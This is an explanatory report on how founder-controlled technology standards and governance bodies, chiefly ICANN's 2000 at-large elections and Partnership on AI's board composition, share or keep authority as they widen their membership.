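# How founder-controlled technology governance bodies hand authority to wider memberships

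## What founders control and what a handover transfers

Private organisations make many of the rules for digital technology, including how web pages work, how the internet keeps its names and numbers consistent, and what counts as careful testing of an AI model. Many of these organisations began under the control of a founder, which could be a person, an institution, a group of companies or a government. Founders often later give up part of that control to a wider group of companies, charities, academics, engineers or public bodies. This handover can take a single day, when a contract runs out, or decades, and it seldom covers everything the founder held.

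Most of the cases come from five bodies. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, coordinates the domain name system, which matches names such as example.org to computers' numerical addresses. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the standards behind web pages. Partnership on AI brings together companies and non-profit groups to write recommendations on artificial intelligence. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a technical standard for recording where a picture or video came from and how people have altered it. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of companies that build the most capable AI models.

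### Why these bodies start under a founder

Speed is one reason founders start a body under an existing host. According to W3C (2022), Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the Web, founded W3C in 1994, when the technology was moving so fast that it urgently needed a single coordinating organisation. He accepted an offer to host it from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had experience with consortia. A host already has a payroll, lawyers and a bank account. The Joint Development Foundation, the legal home of C2PA, offers a similar service, with a free basic version. It provides ready-made agreements, non-profit status, and the means to collect funds and hold copyrights without setting up a new corporation. C2PA's charter needed the signatures of only two steering committee members to take effect.

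Consulting everyone first takes longer. According to the Federal Register (1998), the US government asked for public comments in July 1997 on the policy that led to ICANN. It received more than 430, running to some 1,500 pages, then issued a draft proposal in January 1998 and its final statement that June. AI companies now face the same choice between speed and consultation. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

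Trust can also put one person in charge. In 1972 Jon Postel, a computer scientist, began keeping a notebook of the socket numbers in use on the Arpanet, the US Defense Department network that preceded the internet. ICANN traces the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), the registry function at the centre of its work, to that notebook. Nobody elected Postel, but engineers needed a single list, and one careful person was enough to keep it while the network was small.

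A new body's first money usually comes from someone with a stake in its subject, because it has no members to charge and no record to show a charitable foundation. Apple, Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google and its sister company DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft paid for the early years of Partnership on AI with multi-year grants, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. This and the founders' other advantages tend to bring control, whether or not anyone planned it. For example, a founder that keeps the list decides what goes on it, and one that employs the staff has a say in how many there are.

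### Four kinds of founder

A founder controls a body mostly through reputation, often with little on paper. This makes the control awkward to hand over, since nobody can transfer a reputation to a committee. Berners-Lee gradually stepped away from most W3C decisions while starting other organisations, but he keeps a permanent place on its board (W3C, 2023). This is a reserved seat, which belongs by rule to a named founder or category.

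A host institution provides the body's legal existence. W3C eventually had four hosts: MIT, Keio University in Japan, the European research consortium ERCIM (which replaced the French institute Inria in 2003) and Beihang University in China, which joined in 2013. The hosts managed the members and employed the staff, who worked under W3C's own managers. A host can shape a body without voting on its standards. When W3C announced in 2022 that it would leave this arrangement, it complained that its team was small and limited in size, and that the hosted model made it slower to acquire skills in new fields.

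Companies that found a body together control it through seats and fees. Adobe, Arm, Intel, Microsoft, Truepic and the BBC, a public broadcaster, formed C2PA's first steering committee. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Rivals in such a group monitor each other, which gives some protection against any one of them but not against an interest they all share.

A government sponsor exercises control through law or contract. The US government held a contract for the IANA functions, and in 2016 NTIA, the Commerce Department agency in charge, announced that it intended to let the contract expire on 1 October. The agency called this the final step in a commitment that three administrations had supported. A government can end its role simply by letting a contract expire, an option that a person or a host institution may not have.

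A body can have more than one kind of founder. W3C had both a person and several hosts, and a registry that began with Postel was also backed by a government contract. But a legal host is not always a second founder. Under C2PA's charter, the Joint Development Foundation mostly checks that the project stays within the foundation's corporate purpose and policies, and the companies run the rest.

| Body | Founded | Founder | Purpose | Handed over so far |
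|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN | 1998 | US government, building on Jon Postel's registry | Coordinate the domain name system | US contract ended in 2016; community groups approve changes to the most protected bylaws |
| W3C | 1994 | Tim Berners-Lee, with MIT as first host | Develop open web standards | Own legal body since January 2023, with a member majority on the board; Berners-Lee keeps one seat |
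| Partnership on AI | 2016 | Six technology companies, with non-profit groups | Guide AI towards public benefit | Half the board seats to non-profits from the start; company seats later open to firms that were not founders |
| C2PA | 2021 | Adobe, Arm, BBC, Intel, Microsoft, Truepic | Set standards for the source and history of digital content | Steering committee seats for later arrivals, including Twitter and TikTok |
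| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Share safety practice and research on advanced AI | Membership for further AI developers, including Amazon and Meta; board still drawn from member firms |

### Six powers that can move separately

Control over a body is a bundle of powers, and a founder can give away one while keeping the rest. Six of them matter for a handover:

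1. Choosing the governing body, which is the board or steering committee with final authority over budget, rules and strategy.
2. Admitting members, the people or organisations that formally belong. Some members can vote and others cannot.
3. Settling disputes, including the last word when someone appeals.
4. Controlling money and staff: who sets the budget, who hires, who pays.
5. Owning the assets, such as the name, trademarks, website and contracts. A body that loses these may have to start again under another name.
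6. Changing the rules in the bylaws or charter, on which the other five rest.

At C2PA, the steering committee holds nearly all the governing powers. Each steering member appoints its own representative to the committee. The committee admits new parties, manages assets, hears appeals against its own decisions (together with the chairperson, whom it approves) and decides whether to adopt new versions of the charter, which the legal host drafts. General members may join every working group, the teams that write the specifications, but have no seat on the committee. Contributors, the lowest of the three membership levels, cannot take part in the votes held when consensus fails. When TikTok moved up from general member to the steering committee in July 2026, as C2PA (2026) announced, it gained a share of almost all these powers at once, but only one vote.

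In other bodies these powers are more separate, so handing over one can make it look as if the founder has given up control when it hasn't. Suppose a company called Alder founds a council to certify home sensors and appoints all nine of its directors. Alder later lets the members elect all nine, but it alone still decides who may join, and 30 of the 40 members are its suppliers. Each member has one vote for each seat, so the suppliers can fill the whole board with people Alder likes. The council's decisions may not change, even though Alder has given up its most visible power.

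In a fairer version of the example, Alder has no say over who joins but keeps three reserved seats on the nine-member board. The bylaws require three quarters of the directors to approve an amendment, which is a supermajority, a threshold above one half. Three quarters of nine is 6.75, so an amendment takes seven votes, and the six elected directors cannot pass one by themselves. Alder therefore has a blocking minority, a group too small to pass a decision but large enough to stop one, which is all it needs as long as the existing rules suit it.

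The power to change the rules therefore deserves the closest look, because whoever holds it alone can take back elections or seats already granted. Even this power can be divided. ICANN's board proposes amendments to the "fundamental bylaws", its most protected rules, and groups representing different parts of the internet community approve them. On 3 May 2026 the board proposed changes to two articles. Two months later the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026) certified that four groups had agreed: those for internet addresses, country-code domains, generic domains such as .com, and individual users. The committee of governments was not among the four, though its representative also signed the notice.

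### Whom a body must serve under US tax law

Founders choose a legal form as well as a board. In the United States, the tax category that goes with that form affects whose interest the body has to serve. The two relevant categories are both in section 501(c) of the tax code.

Section 501(c)(3) covers charities. The US tax authority, the IRS, requires them to operate exclusively for exempt purposes such as education, science or relief of the poor, limits how much they may lobby, and bars them from taking part in election campaigns. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, which makes the category attractive to bodies seeking philanthropic money. The rule most relevant to handovers appears in a regulation quoted in a 1967 IRS ruling, which says a charity must serve "a public rather than a private interest" and counts the creator's interests as private. A founder who steers a charity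 for private benefit therefore breaks a condition of its tax exemption, however many votes the founder holds.

Section 501(c)(6) covers business leagues, which include trade associations and chambers of commerce. Under the IRS's *Exemption requirements*, a league must promote a common business interest and work to improve conditions across one or more lines of business. Doing favours for particular persons does not qualify, and the league needs "meaningful membership support". Separate IRS guidance allows a league to lobby on matters relevant to its purpose and engage in some political activity. A league can therefore exist to benefit an industry, but cannot properly exist to benefit one founder.

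ICANN, W3C and Partnership on AI chose charitable status. *Why is ICANN tax exempt?* (2015), a post on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, describes ICANN as an odd sort of charity because it supports neither the arts nor the poor, but the legal meaning of charity also includes work that lessens the burdens of government. The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6). C2PA has essentially no separate status because it is a unit within the Joint Development Foundation's company, which is part of the Linux Foundation family. The Linux Foundation is itself a 501(c)(6).

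The Frontier Model Forum's tax category allows its board to put the common interest of AI companies first. Partnership on AI would risk its tax exemption by doing the same. The Forum describes its work as a public benefit and does not lobby, but its tax category requires neither. It is funded by fees from its member firms, so it depends on the companies it would have to contradict to put the public first. Partnership on AI also takes company money, but it accepts its main corporate funding only as general support that the donor cannot tie to a project.

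Charitable status gives members only limited protection against a founder. It does not give them a vote, and enforcement is mainly up to public authorities, so a member who thinks a founder is misusing the body can complain to those authorities. Day to day, charitable status is more useful for disclosure. After its relaunch, W3C undertook to publish its bylaws, tax documents and financial statements, and to have an outside auditor check the accounts every year. Anyone can then look up how much of its income comes from each source.

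### Four outcomes and a sign of each

Independence is the ability to decide against the interest of any single founder, funder or member group. Partnership on AI says its partners "collectively contribute, but never individually dictate", which rules out control by one company but doesn't address what happens when all the companies agree. The bylaws offer more protection in that case because they require as many directors from non-profit organisations as from companies. Partnership on AI's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* describes a later revision that opened the company seats to firms that were not founders and planned for 18 directors. In 2026 the chair passed from Jerremy Holland of Apple to Jatin Aythora of the BBC, Partnership on AI announced. These arrangements make independence possible, but the evidence that a body has it is a recorded decision that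 took effect despite opposition from a major founder or funder.

Capture means that a body's decisions come to serve one interest group over its stated purpose. The concern dates back to ICANN's beginnings. In 1999 the Department of Commerce assured a congressional committee that it shared the goal of a corporation that "protects against capture by a self-interested faction". Newcomers can also capture a body, and a founder who leaves in a hurry may make that easier. A sign of capture is that the same group keeps winning contested decisions while objections based on the body's stated purpose go unanswered. A single win is weak evidence because every contested decision favors someone.

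Founder entrenchment occurs when founders keep decisive control after formally sharing authority, as with Alder's three seats. The sign of it is that no rule change can pass without the founder's consent. A reserved seat alone is not enough. Berners-Lee has one permanent seat on the W3C board, but members hold the majority, so the seat does not give him a veto. Entrenchment differs from capture because it concerns who makes the decisions, not whose interests they serve. An entrenched founder may use this control faithfully for years, but the members have no remedy if that stops.

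Stagnation is easier to measure. The body keeps its form, meetings and website but loses members, money, output or influence. This appears as a fall over several years in the number of members who renew or in the work the body publishes. A handover can cause stagnation if the founder's money and attention leave along with the founder's control, but so can a founder who keeps control too long. An independent body can also stagnate once the people building products no longer care what it decides. W3C counted more than 400 member organisations and nearly 500 standards when it relaunched in January 2023, and later counts can be compared with those figures.

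## Choosing who may vote: ICANN from 1998 to 2002

A founder that wants to share control with members first has to decide who the members are. ICANN began with no members, and within four years it had tried choosing directors through votes by individuals, votes by organisations and appointment, for a time using all three at once. Ordinary internet users voted for directors only once, in October 2000.

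### A first board chosen in private

Until 1998 the US government exercised its authority over internet names and addresses through contracts. Jon Postel kept the IANA registry at the University of Southern California under one, and Network Solutions registered .com names under another. In June 1998 the Commerce Department issued a policy statement, known as the White Paper, that proposed passing this work to a private non-profit corporation. The department wanted a board that reflected different functions and regions, but it did not promise every internet user a vote. According to BTW Media's *The 1998 White Paper's narrow bargain*, the White Paper left the design of any membership open.

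Postel and Joe Sims, a lawyer at the firm Jones Day, wrote most of the plan for the new corporation. Tech Monitor (1998) reported that they released it with the initial directors already named. The department had received at least two other plans, one of them from the Boston Working Group, which objected to the lack of open nominations for the board.

Outsiders learned only afterwards how the interim board members had been chosen. Sims told a public meeting that Postel had collected suggestions, picked candidates and asked him to contact them, as Nick Patience reported in November 1998. By the time Sims reached them, others had already been in touch, including senior IBM executives and representatives of European and Australian governments. Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on internet policy, and IBM's Roger Cochetti sounded out Esther Dyson, the technology writer who became interim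 chair, at a meeting in Aspen that August, according to Tech Monitor, and Sims later emailed her. Cochetti also helped raise money for ICANN's early stages.

Postel died on 16 October, nine days before the directors first met in New York. ICANN (1998) then announced that it had "elected its Initial Board", although it had no members to vote.

ICANN's first directors were appointed and meant to be temporary, but they would also write the rules for choosing the permanent ones. InternetNews' *ICANN Taps Interim Leaders As Transition Begins* reported that the group hoped to have a full board by the autumn of 1999. The plan had been vague about representing users, but by November the initial board had announced that it wanted a membership and an elected board (Praxagora, 1998). It had until the end of 2000 to put one in place.

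Seats on the board carried real power. In November 2000 the board agreed to add seven new top-level domains (address endings like .com), and its staff then negotiated contracts covering nearly every aspect of how the companies running them would operate. In *ICANN, “Internet Stability,” and New Top Level Domains*, Weinberg called this role historically unprecedented and very different from Postel's. The Commerce Department kept oversight of the whole arrangement until 2016.

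### Nine public seats become five

ICANN's original design gave the board eighteen seats besides the president's. Nine went to "supporting organisations", groups of companies and technical bodies that dealt with names, addresses or technical standards and chose their directors by something like a caucus. The other nine were for "at-large" members, individual internet users anywhere in the world.

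The supporting organisations filled their nine seats first. The public seats took longer because the board could not settle how users should choose directors. At a meeting in Los Angeles in November 1999, it favoured an indirect system in which users would elect a council and the council would pick the directors. Non-profit groups objected strongly at the next meeting, in Cairo in March 2000, and the board decided instead that users would vote directly, but only for five seats, one for each of five world regions.

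Four of the original appointees kept their seats, and the board extended their terms into 2002. Critics called them "board squatters". From November 2000, the board consisted of these four, five directors elected by individual voters, nine chosen by organisations, and the president, who held a seat by virtue of the job. Karl Auerbach, one of the five elected directors, complained in testimony posted on his website CaveBear (2001) that the election had covered only some of the promised seats and that the winners had received shorter terms than their unelected colleagues.

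### How the 2000 election worked

Any individual with an email address and a verifiable postal address could join free of charge. Applicants filled in an online form between 25 February and 31 July 2000. ICANN then mailed each applicant a personal identification number, which they had to enter on the website by 8 September to become voting members.

A nominating committee appointed by the board named 18 candidates across the five regions. Others could reach the ballot with endorsements from 2 per cent of the active members in their region, or from 20 members if that was more, and the endorsers had to come from at least two countries. ICANN's draft rules had required 10 per cent, which critics saw as a way to keep outsiders off the ballot. No region could have more than seven candidates.

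Members ranked the candidates in order of preference. If nobody had more than half of the first choices, the last-placed candidate was eliminated and those votes went to each voter's next choice. This was repeated until someone had a majority. Voting ran online from 1 to 10 October.

ICANN (2000) published the turnout, and *The End of the Experiment* (Palfrey, 2004) gives the votes for each winner. The application figures are ICANN's preliminary ones.

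| Region | Applications | Members | Votes cast | Turnout | Winner | Winner's first-choice votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 787 | 321 | 130 | 40.5% | Nii Quaynor | 67 |
| Asia, Australia, Pacific | 93,782 | 38,397 | 17,745 | 46.2% | Masanobu Katoh | 13,913 |
| Europe | 35,942 | 23,519 | 11,309 | 48.1% | Andy Mueller-Maguhn | 5,948 |
| Latin America, Caribbean | 6,486 | 3,571 | 1,402 | 39.3% | Ivan Moura Campos | 946 |
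| North America | 21,596 | 10,694 | 3,449 | 32.3% | Karl Auerbach | 1,074 |
| Total | 158,593 | 76,502 | 34,035 | 44.5% | | |

Only North America needed more than one round of counting. Auerbach, an engineer at Cisco, led there with 31 per cent of first choices and won a majority in the fifth round. ClickZ's *The Election Is Over* (2000) lists the computer scientist Barbara Simons second with 771 votes and the law professor Lawrence Lessig third with 725. Auerbach and Mueller-Maguhn had both long publicly criticised ICANN's management, so the election, whatever its faults, did not simply return the board's favourites.

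### Turnout, access and fraud

The turnout looks high or low depending on the group it is measured against. An executive at election.com, the company that ran the voting, compared the 45 per cent with the 13 to 18 per cent it usually saw in private elections. But the 45 per cent counted only people who had already filled in a form, waited for a letter and gone back to a website, a process that weeds out people with little interest. Of the people who applied, 22 per cent voted. Palfrey divided the number of voters by an estimated 375 million internet users and got less than 0.01 per cent.

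The most serious practical failure came before the vote, during voter registration. ICANN had planned for fewer than 10,000 registrations and received more than 158,000. In the last days of July, a surge, mostly from Asia, overwhelmed its server, and an unknown number of people gave up trying to register. ICANN refused to extend the deadline because a delay would have pushed the election into the next year.

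Much of what outsiders know about the conduct of the election comes from the Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections*. The Carter Center, founded by former US president Jimmy Carter, observes national elections around the world. Chuck Costello, who wrote the report, had sat on the committee that designed the election, and he admitted that his committee work was not strictly independent observation.

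Costello found that the postal check stopped casual cheating, but several people could register at one address with different emails, and a determined person could register more than once without much trouble. Someone in Asia had apparently registered people in batches, which raised the possibility of one person voting for many. A Japanese non-profit group later reported that a Japanese corporation and some government agencies had solicited registrations and votes for a Japanese candidate. Costello thought it "virtually impossible to assess" whether the voter list was sound. He still judged the registration process, though seriously flawed, good enough for a first experiment. He added that some would argue the low stakes were a safeguard, since nobody would bother to steal the election. He reported no proven fraud that changed a result.

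Asking people to vote for an employer's or a country's candidate is ordinary campaigning, but it becomes a problem when the electorate is so small that one employer could supply most of the voters. In Africa, Quaynor received 67 of 130 votes and would have fallen short of a majority on the first count if two of his voters had switched to a rival. In Latin America, just over 700 votes were enough for a majority, and a medium-sized company could have found that many voters among its own staff.

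Under the regional design, a vote cast in Africa counted for over 130 times as much as one cast in the Asia-Pacific region. The design also limited the harm a group could do by capturing a region, since it would win only one seat in nineteen. Asia-Pacific voters cast more than half the votes, so they alone could have decided all five seats if the board had filled them from a single worldwide ballot, as some internet veterans preferred.

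### A smaller electorate nobody tried

ICANN had promised to study the election before deciding its next step. It gave the job to a committee under Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, with Dyson and Costello among its members. The ICANN At-Large Study Committee's *Final Report on ICANN At-Large Membership* (2001) dismissed an electorate based on email addresses as expensive, hard to verify and "obviously open to national capture". The committee proposed that individuals who held a domain name and paid a fee should elect six of the nineteen directors.

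Domain name holders have a direct interest in ICANN's work, and they have usually paid for the name, which is some evidence that they exist. But limiting the vote to them leaves out most people who use the internet. Wagner (2001), in *ICANN Stifling Public's Voice?*, reported the complaint that the committee wanted less representation for individuals when the evidence pointed to more. According to notes in the Berkman Center's *ICANN At Large Study Committee* (2001), Hans Klein of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaign group, objected at a public meeting that an even split of nine seats and nine would become six against twelve, with industry and experts holding the twelve. A separate study by non-profit groups and academics, funded by the Markle Foundation, also recommended that a public membership elect some directors, but with membership open to everybody.

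The two studies disagreed about who should vote and how many seats they should fill. Both recommended that elections continue.

### Lynn's case and the end of public elections

Stuart Lynn, ICANN's president since 2001, went further than either study. In ICANN's *President's Report* (2002), presented to the board that February, he wrote that ICANN could not accomplish its mission as it stood, and gave three reasons.

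ICANN most needed agreements with the 243 country-code registries, which run domains such as .ca, and the operators of the root servers, the machines at the top of the name system, but most in each group had not signed one. Registries without agreements did not pay their share, which left ICANN $400,000 to $500,000 short every year, and Lynn thought a properly funded ICANN would need three to five times its existing budget. ICANN also spent too much effort on process, and Lynn called the argument over at-large membership the largest single distraction.

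He said that voting by a "self-selected pool of unknown voters" was "fatally flawed" because there was no global voter roll and no consistent way to check identity. He argued that governments had a better claim to speak for the public than a few thousand volunteers did, and proposed a board of 15 trustees. Governments would nominate five, a nominating committee would nominate another five, and the last five would hold their seats by virtue of other posts, such as the chairs of the policy councils.

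Lynn's first two problems were real, but elected directors had not caused them. The country-code registries were holding back before anyone voted in 2000, and the five elected directors, on a board of nineteen, could not stop it from raising money. His third complaint is stronger, since the election took staff time and a good deal of postage, and the Markle Foundation's $200,000 grant covered only part of the cost. But much of the time was spent arguing about whether to hold elections at all, and the board could have ended that argument by keeping to the original plan.

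The board sent Lynn's proposals to a reform committee, which reported in June 2002. The committee proposed an ombudsman to receive complaints from the public, according to the Center for Effective Government's *No ICANN Fix It*. The board dropped the idea of seats chosen by governments. The new bylaws took effect that December, and the five elected directors left office on the 15th.

A Nominating Committee now chose eight of the fifteen voting directors. Three supporting organisations chose two each, and the president held the last seat. Most of the Nominating Committee's members were delegates from ICANN's various groups, so it was less closed than the circle that had picked the 1998 board. Individual users got an At-Large Advisory Committee, which could advise the board and send five delegates to the Nominating Committee. The Advisory Committee also had a liaison on the board who could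 speak but not vote.

Palfrey found that almost all public comments on the reform were hostile, especially to ending elections, and he saw no sign that they had influenced the board. The law professor Tamar Frankel (2002) wrote that the proposal to abolish elected directors showed how little ICANN's staff cared about its legitimacy. Vint Cerf, who chaired the board, defended the change by saying everyone had understood that the first structure was an experiment (ICANN, 2002), but many of the people who registered in 2000 had not.

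### Auerbach's fight to see the books

Meanwhile, Auerbach, an elected director, was suing ICANN. He had asked for its records, including the general ledger, in November 2000, soon after his election. Nine months later the management offered him access if he signed an agreement that let ICANN decide what he could see and copy. The board had never ratified this agreement. IT World Canada's *Court orders ICANN to open its books* reports that he refused because he thought the conditions unacceptable for a director.

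Auerbach went to court in March 2002 with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Lynn called the allegations "way off target" in a statement circulated by the mailing list Politech (2002). But the law favored Auerbach. The California Corporations Code gives every director of a non-profit corporation an "absolute right" to inspect and copy its records at any reasonable time, as the Los Angeles Superior Court (2002) noted in its ruling.

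Judge Dzintra Janavs ruled for him on 29 July. ICANN had to hand over the non-confidential electronic files that week and let him inspect paper records at its office. The Register's *ICANN director to see accounts* (2002) reported that he could look at confidential material but not copy it. CRN's *ICANN Board Member Wins Access to Records* reported that he also had to give ten days' notice before releasing anything marked confidential, so that ICANN could ask a court to stop him.

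State law gave the right Auerbach won to appointed directors as well as elected ones, but of the nineteen directors, only he, an elected critic, went to court to use it. He waited 20 months for the ruling, and his seat ceased to exist less than five months later, so the delay served the management almost as well as a win would have.

### Did the insiders keep control?

ICANN had critics before the reform. Michael Froomkin (2000), in *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace*, argued that the Commerce Department was using a private corporation to make rules that the law required a government agency to make through public notice and comment, subject to court review. In his view, the department was violating either the Administrative Procedure Act or the constitutional limits on delegating public power. Jonathan Weinberg (2000), in *ICANN and the Problem of Legitimacy*, doubted ICANN's claim to act by consensus,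 writing that it had no procedure for telling whether a consensus existed and often acted without showing one. *Ruling the Root* (2002), Milton Mueller's history of the period, describes a coalition of technical leaders, trademark owners and large companies that set up ICANN largely on its own terms. Jonathan Zittrain (2002), who reviewed the book, thought that the unusual origins of internet coordination helped explain the depth of Mueller's frustration with ICANN.

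The record supports them on who held power. Postel's appointees, joined by directors from the supporting organisations, wrote the election rules, opened five public seats instead of nine and extended the terms of four of the appointees. Those four and the organisations' nine directors then outnumbered the five elected directors on the board that abolished the elected seats. The voters could not have stopped any of this. Outsiders had little influence through other channels either. Anyone could ask the board to reconsider a decision, but according to a study Palfrey cites, the board had formally answered 26 such requests and rejected all but one.

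The evidence that the insiders used this power for private ends is weaker. In August 2002 the board approved a paid waiting list for expiring domain names, run by VeriSign, the company that had taken over Network Solutions, despite overwhelming public opposition and the advice of its own names council. This one decision fits the pattern of capture. But in October 2002 the board took the .org registry away from VeriSign and gave it to the Internet Society, a non-profit group, after outside evaluators rated its bid highly. Together, the two decisions are hard to reconcile with a board controlled by VeriSign.

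The defenders were right that an online vote could be captured, and the Asian registrations show how that might start. They were less convincing when they argued that this risk ruled out elections. Bildt's committee, which feared capture as much as Lynn did, had proposed an electorate that would be harder to capture, and the board never tried it. The argument from stability is weaker still. Auerbach embarrassed the management, but nobody showed that he or the other elected directors had endangered the name system.

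Weinberg himself did not think elections could solve the problem. In a passage quoted in Caslon Analytics' *ICANN and UDRP profile*, he wrote that they could bring in more voices but could not make ICANN reflect the internet community. Palfrey was harsher about the mixed board of 2000, which he called a "semidemocracy". Its elected minority gave the impression that users had a say, but users could not remove directors who ignored them any more than they could under a wholly unelected board.

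### Three electorates and how each goes wrong

| Who chooses | How ICANN used it | What it offers | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Five directors, 2000 to 2002 | Critics can win seats without the board's approval | Few people vote, so an employer, a country or a campaign can supply a majority |
| Organisations | Nine directors until 2002, six under the new bylaws | Voters are easy to identify and know the subject | Those with money at stake turn up, and the public does not |
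| Appointers | The first board, then eight directors through the Nominating Committee | Skills and regions can be balanced deliberately | Insiders choose people like themselves |

Individual voting works best where members have something to lose and a record to check. A professional society can do it easily, since its members pay fees and care about the subject. ICANN tried it with hundreds of millions of possible voters, nearly all of whom had never heard of ICANN. Organisations are easier to count, but someone has to decide which kinds get a vote and how many each. Lynn complained that most businesses outside the domain name industry stayed away and that advocates for special interests took their place. Appointing directors avoids both problems, but people then argue over who chooses the appointers. ICANN's solution after 2002, a committee of delegates from many groups, was reasonable,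 but it gave ordinary users no way to vote a director out.

The number of public seats mattered as much as who filled them. Suppose that changing ICANN's bylaws took two thirds of all nineteen directors, or 13 votes. Nine public directors voting together could have blocked any change, but five could not, because the other fourteen had enough votes without them. Bildt's committee saw this danger and asked for a supermajority to protect the public seats. A two-thirds rule would not have protected the six public directors it proposed, because the remaining thirteen could still have changed the bylaws. A three-quarters rule, which takes 15 votes, would have protected six directors or even five. By cutting the public seats from nine to five, the board gave up much less than it had first promised, and it kept the power to remove the remaining five.

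## Dividing board seats between founding companies and others: Partnership on AI

ICANN's board cut the public's seats to five in nineteen, too few to block a decision. Partnership on AI began by giving half its board seats to people from outside its founding companies. Those companies funded the organisation and sold the technology it was meant to advise on, so its record is a good test of whether equal numbers are enough to give outsiders authority.

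### Six companies and six outsiders

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft set up the partnership in September 2016, and Apple joined as a founding member the following January. Each had one seat on the board. Google and DeepMind take turns filling theirs.

The other six directors came from universities, charities and research groups. Ravipati, in *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board*, listed them as Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts, Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation, the economist Jason Furman, the AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati, Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. OpenAI counted as an outsider because it was a non-profit lab at the time, though its backers included Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft.

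Besides dividing board seats equally between founding companies and others, Partnership on AI limits what any director can do. Directors oversee the finances and approve the overall research plan, but they do not decide what individual projects find or recommend. This is meant to keep directors from dictating results, including results that would hurt the founding companies' profits.

This rule limits both halves of the board. Rose could not use her seat to make the staff recommend banning a product, nor could Microsoft's director use his to stop them. The outside directors have an equal say over the plan, but they do not vote on the advice, which staff write with contributions from member organisations.

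Partnership on AI calls its members partners. The board approves each application, and the published governance rules don't give partners a vote for directors. The first large intake came in May 2017. Roman (2017), in *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course*, listed eight more companies and 17 non-profit partners, among them Human Rights Watch and EFF. He wondered how much influence the non-profits would have where their views conflicted with the companies' business interests.

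### Were the halves really equal?

Tax filings show roughly how the board seats were divided, because US charities must name their directors in them every year. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* collects the names from 2017 on. The table sorts them by employer, with the 2024 names taken directly from the filing.

| Year | Founding companies | Other companies | Everyone else |
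|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2018 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 2019 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 2020 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 2021 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 2022 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| 2024 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

These lists are imperfect. Rose is missing in 2019 but present in 2018 and 2020, and a filing can include people who served for only part of the year. Still, a clerical error is unlikely to explain the 2018 gap, because Amodei, Kambhampati and Mulligan had all left, and two new outsiders, Angela Glover Blackwell and Ayanna Howard, first appear in 2019. If the 2018 list is right, company directors outnumbered the rest by two to one for at least part of that year.

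The bylaws don't prevent vacancies from making the division of seats unequal. A company can replace a departing director with another employee, but no institution has a successor ready when a law professor leaves, so the companies have a majority until the board finds one.

### Opening the company seats

The original design also reserved the company half of the board for the founders. Partnership on AI later revised its bylaws to open those seats to other companies. It kept the balance between company directors and "public benefit" directors, who come from non-profit, public and academic organisations, and allowed three years for the board to grow to 18 directors.

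Partnership on AI did not date the announcement, but it is probably from late 2021 or 2022. It looks back on the five years since the organization was founded in 2016. The filing for 2021 lists only the old directors, while the filing for 2022 lists six new ones, four of them from outside the companies. The three-year target is also consistent with these dates, since Partnership on AI appointed six directors in 2024 and said they completed the planned expansion.

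Expanding the board from 12 to 18 seats weakened the founding companies, even though companies still held half the seats. On the 12-seat board, a simple majority was seven votes, so the six founders could block any decision by voting together. On the 18-seat board, a simple majority is ten, so the other 12 directors can pass a decision without the founders. The nine company directors can still block a decision if they all vote together. The founders' power over rule changes depends on the threshold, which Partnership on AI did not give in its announcement. If an amendment required three quarters of the board, or 14 votes, the six founders could still block it.

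The last full list of directors, on Partnership on AI's *Our Team* page, has nine from each side:

| Category | Directors' organisations | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Founding companies | Amazon, Apple, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft | 6 |
| Other companies | Capital One, Intel, OpenAI | 3 |
| Public benefit | ACLU, AI Collaborative, BBC, Brookings, Brown University, Ford Foundation, University of Pretoria, University of Washington, Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation | 9 |

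The founders' share of the board therefore fell from half to a third, although all six still had a seat. OpenAI supplied an outside director in 2017, but the board now divides into nine company directors and nine others only if OpenAI is counted as a company. Capital One's director, Prem Natarajan, previously held Amazon's seat.

That list predates three changes that Partnership on AI announced in August 2025. Helen King would replace a Google DeepMind colleague, Roslyn Docktor would replace an IBM colleague, and Christina Colclough, who campaigns for workers' rights, would replace a law professor. The balance stayed at nine each. In its *Annual Report 2025*, Partnership on AI welcomes King and Colclough but doesn't mention Docktor, so it is unclear whether IBM still has a seat.

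There may also be a nineteenth vote. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024, reports 19 voting directors but names only 18 people from outside the staff. The other is probably the chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, whom an older page, Partnership on AI's *Meet the Team*, lists among the directors. If so, neither the nine company directors nor the nine public-benefit directors could outvote the other side without her. The board hires the chief executive and sets her pay, so she can't safely ignore either side.

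The founding companies gave up the chair more slowly. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was chair from the start until 2024, with Sears of the MacArthur Foundation as vice-chair. Holland of Apple succeeded him, followed by Aythora, who runs BBC Research and Development and is the first chair from outside the founding companies. Partnership on AI named Natarajan and Nicol Turner Lee, a researcher on technology and inequality, as Aythora's vice-chairs. Holland's term has ended, and he is now chair emeritus. Partnership on AI did not name a successor from Apple, so the founders may be down to five seats or fewer.

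### How much of the money comes from founders

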